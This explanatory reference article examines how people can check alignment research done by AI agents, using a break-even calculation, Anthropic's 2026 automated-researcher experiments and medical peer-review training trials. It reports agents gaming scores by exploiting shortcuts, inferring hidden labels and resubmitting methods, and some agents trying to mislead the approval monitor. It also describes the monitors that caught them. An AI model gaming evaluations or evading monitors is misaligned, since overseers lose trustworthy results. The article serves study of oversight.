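# Enlarging human capacity to review AI-generated alignment research

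## Why checking limits when AI can help with alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out whether they do. Some of it produces training methods, such as a way to make a chatbot deceive its users less often. Other work produces tests for deception and similar faults, or arguments about what could go wrong with systems that do not exist yet.

AI systems have begun to do part of this work. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude was writing almost all the research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. AI agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs) go further by proposing methods, running experiments and reporting results on an alignment problem. Anthropic has assigned such agents to devise training that reduces deception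 and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

An AAR's output looks much like a short paper: a claim, some code, some numbers and a write-up. Suppose an AAR reports that a new training method halves a model's rate of deception without reducing its abilities. That may be true, or the result may come from a bug in the scoring code, from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from the model learning to recognise the test and behave well only there. The write-up could read the same in every case. A developer who cannot tell these cases apart can either ignore such results and gain nothing, or use them and accept whatever share of them is wrong.

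AI systems sometimes falsely report success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures that developers published in April 2026, both for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary research, because impossible tasks are a harsh setting and both companies have since released newer models.

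Mistakes also do more harm in alignment than in most fields, because developers use the results to decide whether to release new AI systems. They combine many pieces of research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a system is to be safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where a bad result wastes a training run and the team tries again. If the safety argument for a dangerous system has a critical flaw, developers may not get a second try.

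Someone has to check the alignment research that AI produces. A company can run more AI agents by buying more computing power, but the number of people who can judge the agents' work grows slowly. These reviewers' capacity is how many research outputs they can check in a given time and how well they check them. The fewer errors they catch, the more reliable the AI's work has to be before anyone should use it.

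### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How well people can check depends on the kind of task. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of writing the code for an alignment experiment. Lowering a model's rate of sycophantic answers on a fixed set of questions is also a crisp task, because a reviewer can rerun the test to measure the rate.

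Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. They can still be easy to check. Most people can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The harder cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would average out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share.

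Suppose researchers deliberately train a small model to pursue a hidden goal (a "model organism") and find that a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, picks up the goal. Reviewers must then decide how much this should reassure them about a larger model that nobody trained to hide anything, but that might do so in some other way. No experiment available to them can settle this, because it would require putting the larger model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does, which nobody can do safely. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and trials on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much evidence they provide about the larger model.

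Crisp and fuzzy tasks cannot be cleanly separated, so AI cannot simply take the crisp ones and leave the fuzzy ones to people. Bowkis and colleagues point to automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. The task looks crisp because the search either finds something or does not. But the searching system has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the situations, interpret what the other model did and decide what to report, and a reviewer cannot check any of those choices by looking only at the final count.

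Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of the field. He separates work that people can test by experiment from work that they can evaluate only by reasoning and argument. Much current alignment research is of the first kind. One team fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, vary it and try to refute the interpretation, much as they would in biology, but with faster experiments. Threat models, overall strategies and safety arguments are of the second kind, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the checking of the rest. This order seems sensible, though he accepts that the safety argument for the automated researchers themselves would still need some judgement of the second kind.

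### The claim that checking is easier than doing

The hope that people could keep up goes back to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which proposed training AI systems to do alignment research while human researchers moved from producing the work to reviewing it. The plan rested on the belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. Leike, then at OpenAI, was one of its three authors.

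Many ordinary tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts with Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives other examples. Spectators can follow a game they could never play well, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His closest example to reviewing alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each). When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

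Leike also argued that if people could not evaluate alignment research more easily than they produce it, human researchers could not make progress either. Someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else that the solution worked, so every developer would have to solve it independently.

The main doubt is whether alignment research, like a Sudoku, is easier to check than to do. People notice the tasks that are easy to check, partly because those are the tasks they hand to others. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Leike lists exceptions of his own, including nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot test them without laboratory equipment, and the market fills up with supplements that do not contain what the label claims. He also allowed that work designed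 to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, and that checking code without running it might take more effort than rewriting it from scratch.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the claim might be true but that evaluating alignment research is difficult at present. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth's best guess is that his wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, who developed early schemes for AI-assisted supervision, comes from Christiano thinking that checking solutions is generally easy. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* raises a related worry about training, "garbage-in, garbage-out": people want the AI's help because they do not know how to do the work, so an AI that learns from their verdicts will repeat their mistakes.

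Carlsmith replies to Leike's point about human research. When researchers review a colleague's paper, they also know that the colleague is mostly trying to get it right, and some of the confidence that seems to come from the review comes from that knowledge. They may not know this about an AI author, in which case they have to rely more on the paper itself. Carlsmith adds that experts already disagree about which human-written alignment research is good.

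By January 2026 Leike had narrowed the claim somewhat. He called automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and wrote that his team had made little progress on such tasks, even though much of its 2025 supervision research had focused on them. He remained optimistic overall, arguing that researchers have found metrics for progress in several areas and that people will be able to follow a human-level AI researcher's work because alignment is their own field.

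The 2022 claim conflates how long a review takes with how accurate it is. Twelve hours against a thousand shows that reviewing a paper takes far less time than producing it. The 77% agreement between committees is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the committees are right, since both can accept the same flawed paper.

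### The usefulness threshold

A small calculation shows why accuracy matters much more than cost. The calculation is original to this reference, and all its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements of AI alignment research. It allows different ways of improving review to be compared on one scale.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Correctness rate: the share of AI research outputs whose main claim is right | (unknown) |
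| s | Detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that a review catches | 0.3 |
| r | False rejection rate: the share of correct outputs that a review wrongly throws out | 0.1 |
| v | Value of a correct result that reviewers accept | 1 |
| L | Loss from a wrong result that reviewers accept | 10 |
| c | Cost of one review | 0.1 |

The value of one correct, accepted result serves as the unit, so L = 10 means that one accepted error undoes ten good results. A reviewed output is correct and gets through with probability p(1 − r), which adds v. It is wrong and gets through with probability (1 − p)(1 − s), which costs L. Rejected outputs add nothing and harm nothing. Every output costs c to review. The net value per reviewed output is therefore

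net value = p(1 − r)v − (1 − p)(1 − s)L − c

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the usefulness threshold p*, the lowest correctness rate at which using reviewed AI research does more good than harm:

p* = [(1 − s)L + c] / [(1 − r)v + (1 − s)L]

With the baseline values, the share of outputs that must be right for the programme to break even is (7 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 7), or about 0.90.

Suppose 80 of 100 AI research outputs are right and 20 are wrong. Reviewers accept 72 of the right ones, for a gain of 72 units. They catch 6 of the wrong ones and accept the other 14, for a loss of 140. Reviewing subtracts another 10. The programme ends up 78 units worse off than if it had used no AI research, even though four in five outputs were right. If reviewers instead caught 90% of the wrong outputs, only 2 would get through, the loss would fall to 20, and the programme would gain 42 units overall.

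In terms of the threshold, raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 brings p* down from about 0.90 to about 0.58. Most of the fall comes late:

| Detection rate s | Threshold p* |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |

Going from poor to middling review helps little, because at s = 0.5 each wrong output still causes expected damage of 5, several times what a good one is worth. The baseline review is hardly worth having. A programme that accepted everything unread would have no review costs or false rejections, and its threshold would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

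Making review less work barely lowers the threshold here, since halving c only moves it from 0.899 to 0.892. Even with Leike's conference figures, p* is still 0.89 if a result is worth the thousand hours that went into it, which makes c 0.012 for a twelve-hour review.

Reviewing more outputs doesn't change the break-even point, since it multiplies gains and losses alike. It lowers the required p only when the programme has to produce some minimum benefit, say to cover the cost of running the agents. Suppose the programme must yield 20 units of net value a month. With 100 reviews, each has to bring in 0.2 units on average, which requires p of about 0.924. With 400 reviews, each has to bring in only 0.05 units, and the required p drops to about 0.905. Further reviews of the same quality would lower it very little, because it can't fall below the baseline of 0.90. If p is below break-even, reviewing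 more increases the loss. At p = 0.8, the programme that lost 78 units on 100 outputs would lose 312 on 400.

Those figures also hold only if the four-hundredth review is as careful as the first. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a large volume of AI-generated work may push reviewers to hurry and miss more. If going from 100 to 400 reviews cut the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.1, the required p would be 0.924, the same as with 100 reviews.

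Two of the assumptions are probably too optimistic. L may be far larger than 10 when the result is a claim that a system is safe. At L = 100, the baseline threshold rises to about 0.99, and even with reviewers who catch 90% of errors, p must be about 0.93. No single L fits both a slightly inefficient training method and a dangerous system mistakenly declared safe, so p* is better read as a threshold for one kind of result at a time.

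The other is that s stays the same as AI systems improve. OpenAI warned in 2022 that its models might learn to tell human evaluators what they want to hear, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people fail to notice. More persuasive write-ups could then lower s while better research raises p. Good reviewers have the most to lose. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.79.

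The threshold is a correctness rate, used as a proxy for how capable an AI system must be before its alignment research is worth using. More capable systems are presumably right more often, but nobody has measured by how much. A low threshold is desirable because, as OpenAI noted among the limitations of its own plan, the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". Reviewers who catch more errors could use a weaker model, which would be less risky to trust with the work.

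## How Anthropic checked its automated alignment researchers

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 that record in detail the problems people face when they check alignment research done by AI. In both, the AI agents worked on well-defined tasks with a numerical score, the easiest kind to check. The agents still found ways to raise the score that the researchers had not foreseen.

### April 2026: a weak teacher and a strong student

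In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. This is the problem of training a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Alignment researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the weak model stands in for the human supervisors.

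The teacher was a small language model with about half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the student had about four billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

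PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher judges 60% of the answers correctly, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 65% by learning from the teacher's labels instead, it has closed a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

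Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, and the agents shared findings through a forum and a common store of code. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because agents without a starting direction soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

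The comparison with the two authors favors the agents. The authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also send answers to a scoring server as often as they liked and see how well they had done on the test questions each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this let the agents tune against the test. Some of the 0.97 therefore probably reflects how well the agents fitted one particular set of questions.

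### Shortcuts that nobody had predicted

Anthropic had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. For example, it kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces and balanced the coding questions so that agents couldn't infer a question's answer from its difficulty.

The agents found shortcuts anyway. In the mathematics task, the student had to judge whether a proposed solution was right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which is a good way to judge code but doesn't involve learning from a weak teacher. Agents also retrained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, and they worked out some of the hidden test answers from the scores that the server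 returned.

None of the authors had predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, adds that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

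Researchers often test a method on questions that differ from the training questions, expecting tricks specific to the training data to stop working. Wen and colleagues took their mathematics test from a different source and their coding test from harder problems in the same collection. The shortcut methods also passed this standard check, because the same accidental patterns appeared in both the training and test questions. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

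A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong with the method that picked the most common answer, because the score was real and rerunning the code would have reproduced it. To find the fault, a reviewer had to read how the method worked and ask whether the student had learned anything from the teacher. Anthropic therefore calls for people to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

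### Testing the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' better ideas worked outside the chat task by applying two leading methods to mathematics and coding. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the score of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. They explain that it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

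Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, using the company's production training systems. The method estimates how much to trust the teacher's label on each example, combines this with the strong model's own guess, and trains on the corrected labels. It gained 0.5 points on a test with data that nobody had used to develop the method, but this gain was within the noise.

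This trial is weak evidence against the agents. The authors suspect that they themselves were at fault, because they tried only one simple way of obtaining the model's guesses. Anthropic's plain-language account describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that reached 0.97 may never have had a production trial.

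Including the production run, Anthropic tried five times to apply a method in a new setting, and three attempts worked. Five trials of hand-picked methods cannot establish a correctness rate, but three in five is far below the 0.90 that the usefulness threshold requires under this reference's assumed baseline values. A developer who took a high score on the chat task to mean that a method works in general would have been wrong too often.

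### How hard the methods were to follow

The authors report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. Leike, one of the authors, had predicted this result in 2022. The study gives no timings. The authors had also designed the task, and two of them had just spent a week on the same problem, so an outside reviewer would start with less knowledge of it.

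Most of the methods were simple and intuitive, but a few were strange. One of the strange ones, which scored 0.75, chose training examples by checking how well the teacher's label fitted the way the strong model internally grouped similar examples. The human researchers could still follow it because it used familiar ideas from statistics and machine learning.

Wen and colleagues warn that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and research will become a search for higher scores without understanding. They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. Anthropic concludes more broadly that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

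### August 2026: 1,601 methods for ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built much more checking into the process. Their agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, complying with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks"), revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document the model processes ("prompt injection").

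Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and started again. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

The scores came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

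share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

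Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper explaining why the failure arises and why its method should help. The paper had to cite at least five earlier works and set out the training objective, data and settings. The system then locked the text and later posted it beside the score.

An agent therefore could not invent a new rationale once it knew what had worked. Medical researchers register trial plans in advance for a similar reason. Freezing the paper gives a human reader an honest account of what the agent was trying to do. It does not show that the stated explanation is correct, since a method can succeed for reasons its author never thought of.

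A mini-paper is useful to a reviewer only if it describes the program that actually ran, so one AI monitor compared each mini-paper with its code. It rejected a method if the code did something materially different from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Another monitor looked for banned shortcuts in the code, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a more capable model. Approval covered only the exact version of the code checked, and the scoring system rejected any code without it.

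The monitor that looked for shortcuts was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Using the same model is cheap and quick, but the monitor may miss the same things the agents miss. Some agents also tried to argue their way past review. One planned to vary the wording of a forbidden format so that it could defend the format as a generic pattern.

**Isolated held-out tests.** In April, the agents submitted answers to individual test questions, which let them infer some of the hidden labels. In August, they submitted a trained model instead and received only summary scores. The researchers kept the held-out data under a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it, so the protection did not depend on the agents' good behaviour.

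Each failure had one held-out benchmark, which the agents' instructions never mentioned. The benchmark had to test the same underlying fault with different material. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different faults, and fixing one may not fix the other. The material differed more for some failures than for others. For sycophancy, the researchers used a new dataset with longer conversations, but for power seeking, they used more games from a collection the agents had already worked on.

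For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, the researchers tested the trained models with Petri, which they had not used to choose any of the methods. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

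Ten successes out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small, and "success" here means only that a method did better than no training. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 74%. If one accepted error cancels ten good results, as this reference assumes, accepted results must be right about 91% of the time. Showing a 91% success rate with the same confidence would take 32 successes in a row.

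After each run, an AI monitor scanned the full record of every agent's work, including its written reasoning, for signs of cheating. The records were too long to read at once, so the monitor split them into chunks, summarised them, and rated each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. One chunk rated 4 or more was enough to flag the whole record. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to confirm the finding.

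The scan flagged 39 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals (some did more than one). The researchers did not report any of the 39 as their best methods. One had reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

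Resubmitting the same model can badly distort a ranking. On a benchmark of 200 questions where a model gets about half right, chance alone moves the score by about 3.5 percentage points either way. If an agent submitted that model 150 times and each score varied independently by that much, the best score would be about nine points too high.

The 2.4% is a minimum, since it counts only the cheating that the scan found. If the scan caught only half of the cheating, the true figure would be 78 methods, or 4.9%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the scan caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

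### The comparison with human researchers

The August study also recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. All had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the research team implemented and tested the ideas.

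The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents overtook that idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, ideas submitted by six people closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best method closed an average of 85% over several runs.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between the people and the agents, mainly because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. Taking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. They add that the sample may not include the strongest alignment researchers, who may have more time, resources and incentive to develop ideas at the leading AI companies.

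Anthropic read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The experiment did not test whether those 28 researchers could have spotted a flawed method among the agents' proposals, which would have been more useful to know for review. One encouraging sign is that the best human idea for deception and the best agent idea shared a core mechanism that researchers in the field would recognise. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly.

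### The cost of reading everything

Chen and colleagues introduced the mini-papers because the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Even reading the mini-papers would have been expensive, assuming an expert needs four hours to read each one, look through the code and judge the result, and is paid the same hourly rate as the study's human researchers.

1,601 methods × 4 hours = 6,404 hours

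6,404 hours × $150 = $960,600

That is nearly six weeks of full-time reading for each of the study's 28 researchers. At 12 hours per method, Leike's figure for all the reviews of a conference paper, the work would take 19,212 hours and cost about $2.9 million. Even at half an hour per method, it would cost about $120,000.

By the study's estimate, each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use. If all ten teams of five had run for their full 48 hours, model use would have cost about $9,600, excluding the processors used for training. Reading the methods would cost about a hundred times as much on the four-hour assumption.

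Many of the methods may take less than four hours to review. On sycophancy, 98% of them used the same published technique, and a reviewer who has understood one version can review the next more quickly. But the methods became more complicated as each run went on, so the later and generally higher-scoring ones would take longest to read.

### Why ranking could replace the reading

The researchers ranked the 1,601 methods by benchmark score and concentrated on the leaders, so they did not need to read them all. A bug, bad idea or false explanation in a low-ranked method did no harm because nobody was going to use that method. Reading only the top three methods for each failure would take 120 hours and cost $18,000 at the same rates.

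Much of the human work went into checking the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers looked through about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others in the set, and that the responses showed the bad behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the test. Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks and one held-out benchmark, so there were 40 to 60 benchmarks in all, with roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items to inspect. That is a manageable amount of work, and it stays the same however many methods the agents produce.

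All of this depends on trustworthy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested agents that optimized for a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it had trained for. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, all improved on their own, but the average change on tests they had not seen was close to zero.

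Anyone who had relied on those single benchmarks would have wrongly accepted four methods as general cures. The benchmarks caught none of the four failures, which corresponds to a detection rate (s) of zero in the usefulness threshold. Four cases are too few to measure a rate, but with the other values at their assumed baselines, the threshold is 0.93 when s = 0, compared with 0.58 when s = 0.9. Using several varied benchmarks and a hidden one might bring the detection rate close to 0.9, though nobody has measured it.

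Even a good set of benchmarks can reward the wrong thing. In a larger run, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten safety measures at once. The top-scoring version reached 48, and the best version the researchers accepted reached 21.6. Every version that scored above 21.6 failed the same check because it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had added that check beforehand because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without it, a model that had become less helpful would have ranked first.

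The check on general abilities was looser. In the main runs, a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. The paper acknowledges that passing rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged, which a reader who saw only the word "passed" could easily miss.

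The benchmarks also separated poor methods from decent ones but could not reliably pick out the best, though the evidence for this is thin. For deception, the researchers ran the Petri audit on four methods from different points on the leaderboard. The winner and a method from the middle scored about the same, 5.7 and 5.4, on a scale where lower is safer. The method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. For prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middle method.

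Anthropic also tried the approach on a model close to its own products. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The company's full alignment training had closed 72% in the released version. The agents were optimising the Petri score here, so Petri could not serve as an independent test as it had for the small models.

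Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or appeared too rarely in weaker models for anyone to build one. Without a benchmark, agents have no score to improve, and reviewers have no ranking to reduce how much they have to read. Threat models and safety arguments have the same problem.

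## Training more expert reviewers

When alignment research has no benchmark, people have to read and judge it. One proposal is to recruit and train more people who can. More reviewers could read more of the agents' output, and better reviewers could catch more errors. Catching more errors matters much more for the usefulness threshold, because extra reviews of the same quality barely change how often the AI has to be right.

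### How many people the training programmes produce

MATS is a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. It planned its largest cohort so far for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts were accepted. In the four years before that summer, MATS took on 446 fellows, or about 110 a year. It moved to three cohorts a year starting in autumn 2026, so it would train 360 fellows a year if every cohort were as large as the summer one.

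Anthropic's fellowship has also grown quickly. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people, and by its count more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The fellowship now lasts four months. Over 65% of fellows have published work from it, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full time. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency or security.

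Both programmes centre on doing research, and nobody seems to have measured how long it takes before a graduate can review someone else's work unaided. A MATS fellow who completes the longest extension has had about 15 months of practice, and Chen and colleagues required at least a year of experience from the people in their comparison. A year or two is therefore a reasonable guess.

Even several hundred new reviewers could not keep up if they had to read everything. Suppose 300 of a year's graduates stay in the field and each spends four hours a week on review for 48 weeks. At four hours per method, they would review 14,400 methods, the same number that nine experiments the size of Anthropic's August study would produce. The agents in that study needed at most two days per failure.

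### Trials with planted errors

Medical journals have tested reviewer training in controlled trials. No comparable trial of alignment reviewers appears to exist, so this section has to rely on the medical results.

In the largest study, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues assessed 1,256 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and recruited 609 of them. They disguised three published papers about randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. The researchers then gave one group a full-day workshop, mailed another a self-teaching package, and left a third group untrained. They sent out the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

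Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported in a later analysis. The averages afterwards were:

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

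On the second paper, trained reviewers found roughly one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third, the gap had narrowed to between 0.5 and 0.7 of an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers had improved, perhaps through practice or because the third paper was easier, and not because the trained reviewers had got worse.

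Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials up to April 2022, reports a slightly more favourable result for error detection. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.2 to 0.9). But this result comes from a single study of 418 reviewers, and the figures match the third *BMJ* paper so closely that they are probably the same data. Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as low and finds little or no effect on the overall quality of reviews.

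Counting errors may understate how well the *BMJ* reviewers did. All three papers deserved rejection, and 76% of the untrained group recommended rejecting the second, against 84% after the workshop and 92% after the self-teaching package. But when a paper has nine major errors, a reviewer needs to notice only one to see that something is wrong. Someone who spots each error 30% of the time, independently of the others, would find at least one in 96% of such papers. If an AI result has one fatal bug in its scoring code, the reviewer has to find that bug, so the 30% is a better guide to the detection rate s than the rejection rates are.

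The trial also included no sound papers, so its data cannot show whether trained reviewers became better judges or just harsher ones.

Longer teaching has not clearly done better. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, gave 78 neurology trainees five manuscripts over a year, each with ten planted errors, and assigned half of the trainees a mentor to discuss their reviews. The mentored trainees did not write better reviews or learn more statistics than the others, and test scores fell in both groups. Only 21 of the 78 finished all five reviews, mostly because they were too busy, so this is a weak test of mentoring. Still, the mentored trainees felt they understood research methods better, just as 81% of the *BMJ* workshop participants had expected their reviews to improve. Judging a training programme by its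 graduates' opinions could therefore easily overstate its benefits.

Training seems to work better when someone can write down what to look for. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who learned to use a checklist tool called COBPeer were more accurate than the journals' usual process at spotting trial reports that left out required information. However, checking for missing information is a fairly well-defined task, and a paper can report everything it should and still be wrong.

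The evidence on longer education is mixed. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational work linking extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing, and suggest trying training that is longer than a one-day workshop but shorter than a one-year course. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) found that most kinds of training and experience, including formal training in statistics, did not predict editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers. Editors' ratings don't measure how many errors reviewers catch, so neither result establishes how much a year of study would raise s.

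### What people who know the question notice

The *BMJ* trial used papers on general topics such as medical records, so that any reviewer could follow them. It provides little evidence about reviewers who have worked for months on the exact question a paper addresses.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had such people review AI work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

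One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, that one of its measures was weak and possibly circular, and that it had barely justified its small training set. He also could not see why the agent's approach mattered, since it did no better than a rival approach of equal capacity.

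The other question was how to build a detector for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. The detector had to warn when new data differed from the data the model was built to handle. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked well, and wrote a paper arguing that internal signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this inference "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. He also recognised that the work closely followed existing papers.

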